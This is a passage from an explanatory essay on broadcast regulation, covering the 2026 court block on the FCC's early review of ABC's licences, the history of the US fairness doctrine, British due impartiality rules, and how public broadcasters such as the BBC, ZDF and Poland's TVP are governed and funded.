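On 25 November the federal judge Loren AliKhan refused to dismiss the lawsuit and stopped the early renewal proceedings while the case continues. Her preliminary injunction rests on a finding that ABC is likely to win and is not a final judgment. CBS News' *Judge temporarily blocks FCC from reviewing ABC's licenses* reports that she listed at least 11 occasions on which Trump called for ABC to lose its licences, and wrote that Carr "has taken President Trump's rhetoric as his marching orders". She did not find the FCC's explanation credible, according to Laughing Place's *Judge Blocks FCC's Early Review of ABC Station Licenses*.

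A retaliation claim requires an official action that would deter a person of ordinary firmness from speaking. AliKhan held that the proceedings met this test even though the FCC had decided nothing, because losing its licences would put a broadcaster out of business. She also found that the threat had already changed what ABC broadcast. Holmes recounts in *Judge Deals Blow to FCC's Push for Early Renewal* that The View had avoided appearances by candidates. Kimmel had put an interview with Talarico on YouTube instead of television, and ABC had decided to livestream a speech Trump gave in July.

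The evidence for these changes came from ABC, which needed to show harm to win its case, and the FCC called the effects minimal and self-inflicted. Nobody ordered ABC to change anything, but a company with eight licences at stake has good reason to be cautious, whatever its lawyers think of its chances. The rule that keeps a station on air during a proceeding protects it from losing its licence before a court has heard the case, but also lets the threat last for years. ABC waited almost seven months for relief, which came three weeks after the November elections, too late to restore anything its programmes had left out during the campaign.

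If Congress had instead written a specific rule with a fixed fine, ABC could have estimated the cost of breaking it, and the FCC would have had to issue a decision that a court could review. Under a vague standard, a broadcaster cannot be sure which programmes are safe, and if it could lose its station, it will tend to avoid anything that might annoy the officials who apply the standard. Those officials can therefore punish speech, and discourage more of it, without finding that anyone broke a rule.

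A precise rule would have its own drawback. WLBT might well have met a fixed quota of local news while still keeping the civil rights movement off the air, whereas the broad standard let viewers challenge the station's record as a whole. But that breadth also helped Carr. The pressure in the WLBT case came from the audience, and the court had to force a reluctant FCC to act, while in 2026 it came from a president whose own appointee ran the agency.

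Carr said on 28 November that the FCC could appeal and would win in the long run, according to TV Technology's *FCC Chairman Carr Remains Defiant Despite Court Striking Down ABC License Review*. Press coverage up to 1 December reported no appeal. The injunction leaves the FCC free to pursue its other investigations of ABC. AliKhan also refused to forbid informal threats, because she found ABC's proposed wording too vague. The first of the eight licences comes up for ordinary renewal in October 2028, while Trump is still in office, when the FCC will again have to decide whether the station has served the public interest.

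## Duties of balance: the fairness doctrine and due impartiality

From 1949 to 1987, the FCC's *fairness doctrine* gave the vague public-interest standard one fairly definite meaning. Broadcasters had to cover controversial issues that mattered to their communities, and when they aired one side of such an issue, they had to give contrasting views a reasonable hearing. In the early 1940s the FCC had told stations not to editorialize at all. Its 1949 report let them take sides as long as their audiences also heard other sides.

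In a letter explaining the doctrine's test, the FCC said that a station could air contrasting views in separate programmes and could choose the speakers and the schedule. Nobody had a right to appear, because the doctrine protected the public's right to be informed. The FCC asked only whether the station had acted reasonably and in good faith. But if no sponsor would pay for the other side, the station had to carry it free, and if nobody offered a programme presenting that side, the station had to find one itself.

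### How a complaint reached a station

The FCC did not monitor stations, so enforcement depended on complaints. Rowan (1984), in *Broadcast Fairness*, traced how the agency handled them. Staff logged each letter and filed about half without a reply. About half of the rest got a five-page form explaining what a complaint must contain, and most people who received it never wrote again. Listeners had to give the date and time of the broadcast, summarize its view and show that the issue was controversial and important. They also needed grounds for claiming that the station had not aired other views anywhere in its schedule, which was hard for someone reacting to a single programme. If a letter met the requirements, the FCC asked the station to respond and ruled on the written exchange. The loser could appeal to the commissioners and then to the courts.

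The FCC pursued few fairness complaints. In fiscal 1973, according to the D.C. Circuit (1979), it received about 2,400 and asked stations to answer 94. For fiscal 1980, Rowan counted 10,301 fairness matters, most of them telephone calls. The FCC asked stations to respond to 28 of these and ruled against the station in six. When it ruled against a station, it usually ordered the station to air more of the neglected side.

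Nearly all complaints concerned the second duty. By the late 1970s the FCC had upheld only one complaint under the first duty, against a West Virginia radio station that had ignored the local controversy over strip mining.

The *personal attack rule*, which the FCC codified in 1967, was more exact than the general doctrine. If someone attacked the honesty or character of an identified person or group while discussing a controversial issue, the station had a week to notify the target, send a script or tape, and offer time to reply. The target was entitled to speak, whereas the general doctrine let the station present the other side itself. News programmes and attacks by candidates on each other were exempt.

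### Red Lion and Tornillo

The leading case arose under the personal attack rule. In November 1964 the preacher Billy James Hargis used a 15-minute programme on WGCB, a small Pennsylvania station, to attack Fred Cook, a journalist who had written a hostile book about Barry Goldwater, the Republican presidential candidate. Hargis said that a newspaper had fired Cook for making false charges against officials. Cook asked for free time to reply, the station refused, and the FCC ordered it to give him the time.

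The Supreme Court upheld the order without dissent in *Red Lion Broadcasting Co. v. FCC* (1969). Justice Byron White reasoned, as Frankfurter had in 1943, from the fact that frequencies were scarce. He concluded that nobody has a constitutional right to a licence, and that a licensee has no right to keep everyone else off the frequency. The First Amendment interest of viewers and listeners therefore came before that of the broadcaster. The Court also found that the doctrine closed a loophole in the equal-time rule, which covers only candidates. Without the doctrine, a station could have banned all candidates and given its airtime to the supporters of one of them.

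Broadcasters argued that stations would avoid controversial issues if covering them meant having to give away airtime. White called this danger speculative, because the FCC had told the Court that stations were not avoiding these issues, and the agency could insist on coverage if they did. He added that the Court could reconsider if experience showed that the doctrine reduced coverage.

Five years later the Court accepted much the same argument from a newspaper. A Florida law gave any candidate whom a paper had attacked the right to a free reply in its pages. Pat Tornillo, a teachers' union leader running for the state legislature, invoked it against the Miami Herald. In *Miami Herald v. Tornillo* (1974) the Court unanimously struck the law down, reasoning that editors who had to print such replies might avoid controversy to be safe. It also held that the choice of what to print belongs to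 editors. Tornillo's lawyers had pointed out that many cities by then had only one newspaper, which left readers with few alternatives, but the Court did not think this justified a government-enforced right of reply.

The opinion in *Tornillo* did not mention *Red Lion*. The two decisions can be reconciled only if government allocation of a scarce resource matters in a way that private dominance of a market does not. Even then, they conflict on how editors respond to incentives. If anything, the pressure on a broadcaster is greater, since a newspaper can add a page but a station can't add an hour to the day. Lyons (2026) notes in *Resurrecting the Equal Time Rule* that *Red Lion* is still good law but doubts that the present Court would decide it the same way.

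### The cigarette ruling

The doctrine's best-known use concerned cigarette commercials, which influenced norms without being presented as arguments. In December 1966 John Banzhaf, a New York lawyer, asked the television station WCBS for free time to answer its cigarette commercials. He wrote that they presented smoking as "socially acceptable and desirable, manly". The station replied that its news and health programmes had covered the dangers of smoking. In June 1967 the FCC sided with Banzhaf, ruling that stations that aired cigarette commercials must give significant time to the case against smoking. It did not require equal time, and officials accepted about one anti-smoking message for every three commercials as enough.

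A federal appeals court upheld the ruling in *Banzhaf v. FCC* (1968). Judge David Bazelon was uneasy about letting an agency regulate speech under a phrase as loose as "the public interest", so he relied on the danger to public health, a narrower and better documented ground. The FCC had said cigarettes were unique, but campaigners soon filed complaints about advertisements for cars, snowmobiles and toothpaste. In 1974 the FCC stopped applying the doctrine to ordinary product commercials.

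Annual cigarette consumption per American adult fell from 4,287 in 1966 to 3,985 in 1970. Congress then banned cigarette commercials on radio and television from January 1971. Stations no longer had commercials to balance, so most of the free anti-smoking messages disappeared too. By 1973 consumption had risen to 4,148. The economist James Hamilton estimated in 1972 that the messages had reduced annual consumption by about 530 cigarettes per person, over five times as many as advertising added. This is more than the recorded fall, so the estimate implies that consumption would have risen without the messages. The economists Eugene Lewit, Douglas Coate and Michael Grossman found in 1981 that the share of teenagers who smoked was about 3 percentage points lower while the messages ran than in the 16 months before.

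These estimates are less secure than those for Globo or the Chinese textbooks because the messages reached the whole country at about the same time, so there were no towns without them to compare. States were also raising cigarette taxes, and warnings had appeared on packets in 1966. But consumption rose again when the messages became rare, even though cigarette commercials had gone too, as one would expect if the messages had been working. If they did work, it may have been because there were thousands of them, repeated at popular hours for three years. On many other issues, a single reply on a Sunday morning would have satisfied the doctrine, and there is no comparable evidence that such replies changed anything.

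### Evidence that stations avoided controversy

In its *Fairness Report* (1985), the FCC turned against its own rule, arguing that the two duties worked against each other. A station could satisfy the first with a small amount of coverage on topics of its own choice, and the FCC presumed that it had. But every controversial programme beyond that minimum could trigger the second duty and bring demands for free time, legal bills and trouble at licence renewal. Stations could therefore comply with the least expense and risk by airing as little controversy as possible.

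Even broadcasters that won their cases spent money and staff time on them. KREM-TV in Spokane, Washington, spent 20 months answering a complaint about its coverage of a bond issue for a world's fair. Its legal costs were at least $20,000, when the city's three television stations together made about $494,000 a year. Its managers and news staff spent about 480 hours on the case. NBC spent about $100,000 over four years defending a documentary on private pensions.

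Other stations told the FCC about programs they had dropped. A radio station in southern California cancelled a series on religious cults, and one in Pennsylvania cancelled a series on the Jewish organization B'nai B'rith because it expected complaints from extremists. When California voted on a bottle deposit, supporters of the measure wired 500 stations to demand two free minutes for every minute that the beverage industry bought. Two-thirds of the stations then refused the industry's advertisements (Hazlett and Sosa, 1998, *"Chilling" the Internet*), so voters in those places heard less from both sides.

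Most of these accounts came from broadcasters who wanted the rule abolished, and many reached the FCC through their trade association. The association also reported that only 45 percent of stations surveyed in 1982 had broadcast an editorial in the previous two years, but stations may also have kept quiet because they feared their advertisers or had nothing to say. Civil rights and consumer groups argued that several of the stations had misunderstood the doctrine, and that their ordinary news would have supplied the contrasting views. The FCC had found no credible evidence in 1974 that the doctrine reduced coverage, and by 1985 its chairman was already publicly criticizing the scarcity argument.

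These objections weaken the evidence about how much controversy the doctrine suppressed. They don't refute the cases in which a named manager cancelled a programme and gave the doctrine as his reason, since a manager can cancel a programme out of fear even when the fear is mistaken. Rowan adds that some managers liked the doctrine. It put little burden on a station with bland programmes, and a record of compliance helped the station defend its licence against challenges.

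A survey reported in the Los Angeles Times (1989) suggests that removing the duty also made stations less willing to present opposing views. After 1987 some fairness obligations still applied to ballot measures, though many stations did not know it. The Public Interest Research Group, a consumer organization, found that 98 percent of stations that acknowledged the duty agreed to present opposing views, compared with 56 percent of stations that thought it had ended. Public-spirited managers may have been more likely to know the rules, so the duty may not explain the whole gap. The survey also left out the option of avoiding the ballot measure altogether.

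### Complaints as a political weapon

The journalist Fred Friendly investigated Fred Cook's complaint and, in a 1975 book that Hazlett and Sosa summarize, described how the Kennedy administration and the Democratic National Committee used the doctrine against conservative radio. They began in 1963 with stations that opposed the nuclear test-ban treaty. For the 1964 election, the party paid for a service to monitor broadcasts and handed out a kit on how to demand airtime. The campaign sent 1,035 letters to stations and obtained 1,678 hours of free airtime. Bill Ruder, a former Commerce Department official, told Friendly that the strategy was to "challenge and harass right-wing broadcasters" until they found it too expensive to continue. The committee helped finance Cook's book on Goldwater by ordering 50,000 copies in advance, and it helped him file his complaints. Most of the stations that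 had carried Hargis dropped him.

The Supreme Court knew none of this when it called the danger of self-censorship speculative. Richard Nixon's staff later threatened the television networks with fairness complaints and licence challenges. Both parties could thus use the doctrine to put pressure on broadcasters without winning a ruling. The small stations that carried preachers like Hargis earned a few dollars for each programme, so one demand for free time could cancel out the income from many programmes.

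### Talk radio after 1987

If the doctrine had suppressed talk about public affairs, such talk should have increased after repeal. Hazlett and Sosa tested this with an industry yearbook that lists each station's main formats. News, talk and public affairs made up 4.29 percent of AM formats in 1975, about 6.7 percent in 1987 and 27.6 percent in 1995. An earlier deregulation, in 1981, removed guidelines on how much non-music programming a station should carry but produced little change.

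The main rival explanation is FM radio. FM sounds better, and it overtook AM in listening share in 1979. The number of FM stations doubled between 1975 and 1995. AM stations that lost their music audience needed programming that did not depend on sound quality, and talk was the obvious choice. Satellite distribution also made it cheap to send one talk show to hundreds of stations. Rush Limbaugh's conservative show went national in 1988, a year after repeal.

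FM is a rough comparison, because repeal freed both bands on the same day. The informational share of FM formats rose only from 4.64 percent in 1975 to 7.39 percent in 1995, so repeal alone did not make stations switch to talk. Hazlett and Sosa accept that AM had an advantage in speech, and argue that repeal let AM use it. The timing partly supports them, because AM had been losing listeners for years before talk took off. Repeal and competition from FM probably both mattered, but we cannot tell from one nationwide change how much each contributed.

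The format data also measure only the amount of talk, so they bear on the first duty, which concerned how much discussion stations aired, but not on the second, which concerned its range. If all of a town's AM stations switched from country music to conservative talk, the data would show a gain in informational programming, though listeners might hear fewer contrasting views than before.

### Repeal and polarization

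A court ruled in 1986 that Congress had never made the doctrine part of the statute, so the FCC could drop it. Congress passed a bill to write it into law in 1987, but Ronald Reagan vetoed it, and the FCC abolished the doctrine that August. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Freedom, Broadcasting, and the Public Interest* recounts the FCC's argument that cable and the growing number of stations had ended scarcity, and that broadcasters deserved the same First Amendment protection as newspapers. According to Magarian (2012), the D.C. Circuit upheld the repeal in 1989 on policy grounds without deciding whether the doctrine was constitutional. The rules on personal attacks and political editorials survived until 2000, when the same court ordered the FCC to abolish them because the agency had never justified keeping them. The FCC deleted the doctrine from its rulebook in 2011, along with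 other obsolete regulations.

Many Americans blame repeal for the country's political polarization, and it may have contributed. Repeal made one-sided talk shows safer to broadcast, and the Fox News studies suggest that a partisan channel can change how people vote. But Fox News is a cable channel without a broadcast licence, so the FCC would have had little power over it even if the doctrine had survived. The parties in Congress had also begun to move apart in the 1970s, while the doctrine was in force. And since the FCC ruled against only a handful of stations a year, keeping the doctrine might not have kept partisan hosts off the air.

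Comparisons between countries don't settle the question either. The economists Levi Boxell, Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro studied 12 countries over about four decades and measured how much more warmly people felt towards their own party than towards others. The gap grew fastest in the United States and narrowed in Britain, which kept its due impartiality rule. But Britain also differs from the United States in its parties, electoral system and the size of its public broadcaster. Repeal may have contributed to American polarization through talk radio, but there is no good evidence that it was the main cause.

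### What due impartiality requires

In the Television Act 1954, Parliament imposed a duty of *due impartiality* on British commercial television from its start. The present duty comes from sections 319 and 320 of the Communications Act 2003, which require the regulator, Ofcom, to set standards for broadcasters. Ofcom's impartiality rules are in section five of its Broadcasting Code, and since 2017 it has enforced them against the BBC as well.

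News on any subject must be duly impartial and duly accurate. In other programmes, the duty covers political and industrial controversy and current public policy. A broadcaster can usually meet it across a series of linked programmes, but on major matters it must include a wide range of significant views and give them due weight, either in each programme or in clearly linked and timely ones. The licence holder may not use its programmes to air its own opinions on these subjects, a restriction close to the American rule that the FCC abandoned in 1949. Local radio has a lighter duty, to avoid giving undue prominence to particular views.

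The Code defines "due" as "adequate or appropriate to the subject and nature of the programme", and adds that impartiality does not require equal time for every view. The impartiality required also depends on the type of channel, what its audience expects, and how clearly the broadcaster signals its approach. Outside the news, a presenter may argue for his own opinion if the programme or series also represents other views adequately. A phone-in host can therefore campaign against a tax as long as callers or guests put the case for it, even if they get less airtime than he does.

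### False balance on settled science

A broadcaster that takes balance to mean one speaker from each side can mislead its audience when nearly all the evidence is on one side. The standard example is British coverage of the MMR vaccine after a doctor suggested in 1998 that it was linked to autism. Researchers at Cardiff University found that 53 percent of people surveyed at the height of the coverage assumed that equal coverage meant equal evidence, and only 23 percent knew that most of the evidence favoured the vaccine.

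In 2011 the geneticist Steve Jones reviewed the BBC's science coverage for its governing body. He praised the coverage overall but criticized an overly rigid idea of impartiality that gave marginal opinions, including denial of man-made climate change, more attention than they deserved. In 2018 the BBC told its journalists that they did not need to include outright deniers of climate change to be impartial, just as they would not invite a guest to dispute the score of a football match.

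A less welcome consequence of treating a question as settled is that broadcasters may not have to balance programmes that deny the settled view. In 2007 Channel 4 broadcast *The Great Global Warming Swindle*, a documentary which argued that human activity was not warming the climate. Ofcom ruled in 2008 that the cause of warming was no longer a matter of political controversy, so the special impartiality rules did not apply to the scientific parts of the film. It found a breach of those rules only in the part on policy towards developing countries. The requirement of due accuracy would have been more useful, but it covers only news.

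American regulators had used similar reasoning with a better result. When a tobacco company demanded airtime to answer anti-smoking messages, the FCC held that stations could reasonably regard the harm from smoking as no longer controversial, and a federal appeals court agreed in 1971. In both countries an official body had to accept that a dispute was over. It could rely on scientists for that judgment, but scientists have no similar authority on whether assisted dying is right or how much a daughter owes her mother. A regulator that declared such a moral question settled would be endorsing a norm.

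### How the two designs differ

The American duty of balance applied once a station had aired one side of a controversial issue, so a station could avoid the duty by not covering the issue. A British broadcaster gains less by leaving controversies out of its news, because every bulletin has to be impartial whether or not it covers one. It can still avoid difficult subjects in its other programmes.

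In both countries the broadcaster makes the first judgment and the regulator reviews it after transmission. The FCC built up its standard case by case and deferred to any reasonable decision by the station. Ofcom applies a published code with detailed guidance and decides for itself whether the broadcaster complied. A code gives broadcasters more warning, but Ofcom must still judge how much impartiality is "due", so its independence from ministers matters a good deal.

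The remedies may explain much of the difference in how people used the two systems. An American complainant could win airtime for their own side, which made the doctrine valuable to campaigners. The FCC described an anti-nuclear coalition that turned down a place on a talk show and threatened to oppose stations' licence renewals until they agreed to run its advertisements free. When Ofcom upholds a complaint, it publishes its finding and may order the broadcaster to air a correction or a summary of the decision, but the complainant gets no airtime. For serious breaches it can fine the broadcaster, and it can revoke a commercial broadcaster's licence.

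## Public service broadcasters: mandate, funding and distance from government

Besides restraining broadcasting companies with licences and balance rules, many countries have set up a *public service broadcaster*, which has a legal mandate to serve the whole public, usually with public money. Politicians write its mandate, raise its money and often choose the people who run it, and they can use any of these powers to influence its programmes. *Arm's-length governance* is the set of rules on appointments, funding and terms of office that keep ministers from doing so.

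Britain and Germany protect public broadcasters from government control in different ways. The BBC has operated under a Royal Charter since 1927, and its independence depends largely on ministers' restraint. In Germany, where the Nazis had used radio for propaganda, the Constitutional Court has enforced broadcasters' independence. In 1961 it stopped Chancellor Konrad Adenauer from running a television channel under federal control, and that year the German states founded their own national channel, Zweites Deutsches Fernsehen (ZDF).

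### What the mandate asks for

The monarch issues the BBC's charter on ministers' advice, after Parliament has debated a draft. The UK government's green paper *Britain's Story* (2025), a consultation document that precedes firm proposals, lists the current charter's five public purposes. The BBC must provide impartial news, support learning for people of all ages, make creative, high-quality and distinctive programmes, and serve the communities of all the UK's nations and regions. The fifth purpose, to reflect the country, "its culture and values", to the world, gives the BBC some say in what British values are.

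Ofcom is supposed to hold the BBC to these duties, but duties this broad are hard to enforce. They matter more as instructions about what to make. The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee's *Time for a “bold, confident and unapologetic” approach* (2026) summarizes a September 2026 letter opposing a proposal to give the BBC a new purpose of driving economic growth. The committee feared that this purpose would push the BBC towards generic programmes that sell abroad. It also wanted the government to fund any new duty or admit that the BBC would have to do less of something else.

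In Germany the mandate comes from the constitution's guarantee of broadcasting freedom. The Federal Constitutional Court wrote in *Applications for judicial review filed against the ZDF State Treaty successful* (2014), its summary of a ruling on ZDF, that the law must ensure that broadcasting presents the existing range of opinions as broadly as possible. Public broadcasters must contribute diversity that the market alone would not supply, but they are not limited to filling gaps left by private channels. Because German parliaments must work within the court's rulings, they have less freedom to change the mandate than a British government, which can rewrite the BBC's purposes at each charter renewal.

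### Who chooses the people in charge

The BBC's board has ten non-executive members, who sit alongside its senior managers. The government appoints the chair and the four members who represent England, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. The board appoints all the other members, including the director-general, who runs the BBC and has the final say on what it broadcasts. Ministers therefore choose half of the non-executives who supervise the BBC's editors, but not the editors themselves.

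Richard Sharp, whom Boris Johnson's government made chair of the BBC in 2021, resigned in 2023 after an inquiry found that he had failed to disclose his part in helping Johnson get a loan. Nobody showed that he had interfered with a programme, but viewers who learn that a prime minister chose someone who had done him a favour have reason to doubt the BBC's coverage of that prime minister.

The Culture Secretary, Lisa Nandy, accepted part of this criticism in July 2026, in the Culture, Media and Sport Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026). She wanted to end the four political appointments to the board other than the chair, which she thought had seriously damaged the BBC's reputation, and to give staff seats on the board. But she wanted ministers to keep choosing the chair, because Parliament summons her to answer for the BBC whenever it is in trouble. That October the committee, by then renamed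 the Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee, went further in its *BBC Royal Charter Review* (2026), which called for an end to political appointments to the board. It also suggested considering an independent process for appointing the chair, according to Cooper-Fiske, in *MPs recommend BBC charter renewal scrapped and licence fee extended beyond TV*.

In Germany, *broadcasting councils* supervise the public broadcasters. Churches, trade unions, employers, charities and other social groups have seats on these councils. ZDF's Television Council elects the director general and oversees programmes, while a smaller Administrative Council supervises the management. In 2009 conservative politicians on the Administrative Council blocked a new contract for ZDF's editor-in-chief, Nikolaus Brender, although the director general wanted to keep him. Two state governments then asked the Constitutional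 Court to review how the members of ZDF's councils were chosen.

The court found that 34 of the Television Council's members, about 44 percent, were part of the state or close to it, including members of governments, party representatives and local officials. It limited such people to one third of each council and of its committees, so that there would be at least two members from outside the state for each of them.

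Some decisions required three fifths of all members, so state-linked members could block them with 44 percent of the seats but not with a third. On the old council of 77, the threshold was 47 votes. If the 34 state-linked members voted together, only 43 others remained. Observacom's *Public Media in Germany* records that the council shrank to 60 members in January 2016. A council of that size needs 36 votes, and at most 20 members are state-linked, so the other 40 can reach the threshold without them.

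A cap on politicians would achieve little if politicians could choose everyone else, so the court barred ministers from controlling the selection of the remaining members and barred leading party figures from taking those seats. Members may not take instructions, and nobody can dismiss them without an important reason. The public must also be able to find out who sits on the councils and what the councils decide.

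These rules are much stricter than the British ones, but Judge Andreas Paulus thought the cap too weak. He argued in his dissent that members of the government should have at most a small presence on the Television Council and none on the Administrative Council, because broadcasters are supposed to scrutinize the government. The majority worried about "circles of friends", informal groups in which council members met along party lines. A trade unionist or a bishop can belong to such a circle without holding political office, so the parties may have more influence than the one-third limit suggests.

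Like any body meant to represent social groups, the councils also have difficulty deciding which groups to include. The court warned that the largest association in each field tends to get the seat and keep it, and it told legislators to counteract this. The states responded by adding seats for, among others, Muslims and gay and transgender people. The court also held that members should speak for the general public and not for the groups that sent them. This rule is sensible but hard to check, because a farmers' delegate can sincerely believe that what benefits farmers benefits the public.

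### Who sets the money

British households need a television licence, which costs £180 a year, to watch live television on any channel or to use the BBC's iPlayer. The fee gives the BBC an income that does not depend on advertisers or on each year's government budget, but ministers set its level. They have frozen it more often than not over the past 15 years or so, and have also made the BBC pay for concessions, such as free licences for some people over 75. According to the UK government, the BBC's licence fee income fell by more than 30 percent over a decade, after inflation. By limiting this income, ministers can force the BBC to drop programmes without specifying which ones.

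In its *Culture Media and Sport Committee BBC Royal Charter Review inquiry response* (2026), VLV, a group that represents viewers and listeners, asks for an independent commission to propose the licence fee after public consultation. Nandy was reluctant, arguing that because people have to pay the fee, someone they can vote out should answer for its size.

In Germany, experts propose the fee and elected parliaments approve it. The broadcasters submit their financial needs to a commission, the KEF, which has 16 independent members, one named by each state. The KEF checks the figures and recommends a monthly fee. The states write the amount into a treaty, which all 16 state parliaments must ratify. The states may depart from the recommendation only for narrow reasons, such as the burden on households, and may not use the fee to punish or reward programmes.

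Germany's procedure for setting the broadcasting fee failed in 2020, when Saxony-Anhalt refused to ratify a rise from €17.50 to €18.36 a month. The Constitutional Court put the increase into effect itself in 2021. KEF, the independent commission that calculates the fee, recommended €18.94 from January 2025, but the states did not enact it, and the fee was still €18.36 in October 2025. An independent calculation makes it easier to see when politicians cut the fee, but only a court could enforce the recommended amount.

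Since 2013 every German household has had to pay the broadcasting contribution, whether or not it owns a television. Meese (2025), in *Broadcasting fee only considered unconstitutional in case of gross failure*, describes the case of a woman who refused to pay, arguing that the public broadcasters lacked diversity and served those in power. A Bavarian court held that the chance to use the programmes was enough to justify the charge, so complaints about their quality were irrelevant. In October 2025 the Federal Administrative Court disagreed, holding that the contribution could be unconstitutional if the public broadcasters' whole output, on radio, television and the internet, grossly failed to offer diverse and balanced opinion over a long period.

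The court sent the case back to Bavaria but gave no sign that it thought the broadcasters had failed to fulfil their mandate. If the Bavarian judges found such a failure, they would have to refer the matter to the Constitutional Court. Payers may not withhold the fee because of bad programmes. In February 2026 another Bavarian court, VG Ansbach, dismissed two challenges to the fee and found no failure of the mandate (*Rundfunkbeitrag, Rechtmäßigkeit eines Festsetzungsbescheides*, 2026).

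The ruling makes the power to charge the fee conditional on meeting the duty of diversity. This is unusual, as viewers in Britain have no comparable way to test whether the BBC deserves its fee. The very high threshold makes a challenge unlikely to succeed, but a lower one would invite judges to decide, whenever a household complained, whether the news included enough conservatives. The court acknowledged that broadcasters can only approach diversity and balance, never fully achieve them, so it is unclear what evidence would prove a gross failure.

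### Whether the mandate should expire

The BBC's charter expires at the end of 31 December 2027, and the BBC will cease to exist unless a new one replaces it. The fixed term of about ten years gives the public and Parliament a regular chance to reconsider what the BBC is for, but it also means the BBC negotiates over its survival with the politicians it reports on. In Germany, the Constitutional Court treats public broadcasting as a constitutional requirement, but a state can still withdraw from the treaties on which particular broadcasters are based, as politicians from the far-right AfD have proposed.

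The Commons committee recommended a permanent charter in October 2026, saying that putting the BBC's existence in question every ten years had created an avoidable opportunity for political interference. Nandy had already used the term "permanent charter", but under questioning in July she explained that only the BBC's existence would become permanent, and governments would still renegotiate its remit, structure and funding every decade. Damian Hinds, a Conservative member of the committee, pointed out that the BBC could not exist without funding. Nandy answered that it was "the nature of democracy" that a future government could always do enormous damage.

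Hinds was largely right about a hostile government, but a permanent charter would still help the BBC in ordinary negotiations. A minister would have to propose a cut and defend it, whereas at present he can put the BBC in danger just by delaying.

Better Media, a campaign group, accepts longer charter terms for the BBC but opposes a permanent charter because it believes technology is changing too fast to give one established institution that protection. *Cross-party MPs back a stronger, more independent BBC* (2026), from the cross-party think tank Demos, proposes making fundamental changes very difficult. Any amendment that threatened the BBC's future would need large majorities in all four of the UK's legislatures, as well as deliberation by a citizens' assembly. This would stop a hostile government with a narrow majority from making such a change, but it would also let a single legislature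 preserve the BBC after most of the country had stopped wanting it.

The government had received over 120,000 responses to its green paper and planned to publish a white paper with firm proposals by the end of 2026. The white paper had not appeared by early December, but LBC's *White House 'concerned' by proposal to extend BBC licence fee* reported that ministers expected to announce their plans the following week.

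### The end of federal funding in the United States

The law protected American public broadcasting strongly against censorship but only weakly against funding cuts. In 1967 Congress created the Corporation for Public Broadcasting (CPB), a private non-profit body, to pass federal grants to local radio and television stations. The law forbade federal officials to direct or control the CPB, and Congress normally approved its funding two years ahead so that anger about one programme would be less likely to cause an immediate cut.

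In May 2025 Donald Trump accused the national networks NPR and PBS of bias and ordered the Corporation for Public Broadcasting (CPB) to stop funding them. CPB replied that it was not a federal agency and did not take orders from the president. In July Congress, at Trump's request, cancelled about $1.1 billion that it had already approved for CPB for the next two years. CPB laid off most of its staff that autumn, and in January 2026 its board voted to dissolve it.

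The cut did the least harm to the newsrooms that Trump had complained about. NPR got only about 1 percent of its revenue directly from the federal government, while some rural and tribal stations relied on CPB for at least half of theirs. Donations rose, but a station with a few thousand listeners in a poor county can't raise much from donations. In December 2025 the body that runs Arkansas's public television voted to leave PBS because it could no longer afford the annual dues of about $2.5 million.

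Advance approval gave the money only limited protection, because a majority in Congress could always reverse it. In 1981 and 1995 Congress took back part of the money it had already approved, and in 2025 it took back all of it. No court could order Congress to pay in the way the German court had ordered the states to.

### Capture in Poland and the European response

The Polish government took over its public broadcaster by changing who appointed the managers. The Law and Justice party won the October 2015 election. In January 2016 a new law ended the terms of the heads of public television and radio and let the treasury minister name their successors. He put Jacek Kurski, a former party politician, in charge of the television company, TVP. Parliament later gave the power of appointment to a new National Media Council, on which the party had a majority. The Constitutional Tribunal ruled in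 December 2016 that the change had wrongly excluded the regulator named in the constitution, but the government left the new council in place.

Viewers in Poland still had private channels, but the public broadcaster, TVP, reached almost everyone. International observers of the 2020 presidential election concluded that TVP had acted as a campaign tool for the incumbent, Andrzej Duda. The law still required it to be impartial, but the people responsible for enforcing that requirement did not want to.

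Removing Law and Justice's appointees was also legally difficult, because secure terms of office protect partisan managers as well as independent ones. When Donald Tusk's coalition took office in December 2023, members of the National Media Council still had years to serve, and President Duda could veto any new law. The culture minister used the state's rights as TVP's owner under ordinary company law to dismiss its managers, and the news channel went off the air for several days. The Helsinki Foundation for Human Rights, which had criticized TVP under Law and Justice, questioned whether the dismissals were lawful.

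The European Media Freedom Act's rules on public broadcasters have applied in the European Union since August 2025. Governments must choose the heads of public broadcasters through open procedures with criteria set in advance, for terms long enough to make them independent. A government may dismiss them early only in exceptional cases, and must give reasons that a court can review. Funding must be adequate and predictable, under procedures set in advance. An independent body or a mechanism free of political influence must monitor compliance.

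The law of January 2016 would almost certainly have broken these rules. The Act offers less help once a government has filled a broadcaster with its supporters, because the same limits on dismissal then restrict the next government. Enforcement is also slow compared with an election campaign, which lasts weeks. The European Commission can take a government to court, but that usually takes years.

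### Evidence on knowledge and trust

People who watch public news seem to know more about public affairs, but it is hard to prove that the news is the reason. In *Auntie Knows Best?*, Stuart Soroka and colleagues (2013) surveyed six countries and compared viewers of public and commercial news with similar characteristics, such as education. On average, viewers of public news knew more about current affairs. The advantage varied between countries and seemed to depend on the broadcaster's legal independence, its share of public funding and the size of its audience.

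This is some of the most direct evidence for arm's-length governance, but six countries are too few to separate the three factors, which tend to occur together. Matching also accounts only for characteristics the survey measured, so a person who chooses the BBC may be more curious than someone with the same degree who doesn't.

By contrast, in a study that followed the same people over time, the economists Andrea Prat and David Strömberg found that Swedes who began watching commercial news after the public monopoly ended gained more political knowledge than those who did not. Many of these new viewers had previously taken little interest in the news. A public broadcaster may serve its viewers well and still miss people whom a livelier commercial bulletin would reach.

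There is better evidence that political control changes content. In Italy the governing parties have traditionally influenced the public broadcaster, RAI. Ruben Durante and Brian Knight (2012) showed that its news shifted to the right after Silvio Berlusconi's coalition won power in 2001. Some viewers changed channels in response, which partly offset the shift. They could do so because other channels were available and the change was large enough to notice.

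The British figures provide little evidence about how political appointments affect trust in a public broadcaster. The share of people who trust BBC News has fallen by 15 percentage points since 2018, and Nandy blames political appointments for some of the damage. But other news organizations in Britain, whose boards the government does not appoint, have suffered similar declines. In polling published by the campaign group 38 Degrees, 59 percent wanted to ban former politicians and advisers from the BBC's board (Hawking, 2026, *New report*), but nobody has shown that such a ban would restore trust.

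### Paternalism, compulsory payment and a metropolitan outlook

John Reith, the BBC's first director-general, wrote in 1924 that "few know what they want, and very few what they need". Critics object that a broadcaster with this attitude imposes its own taste and morals on the people who pay for it. Defenders answer that people, as citizens, want some programmes that they would not choose after a long day at work, just as they may be glad their town has a library they rarely visit. Nandy calls the BBC a shared civic space, like a church hall.

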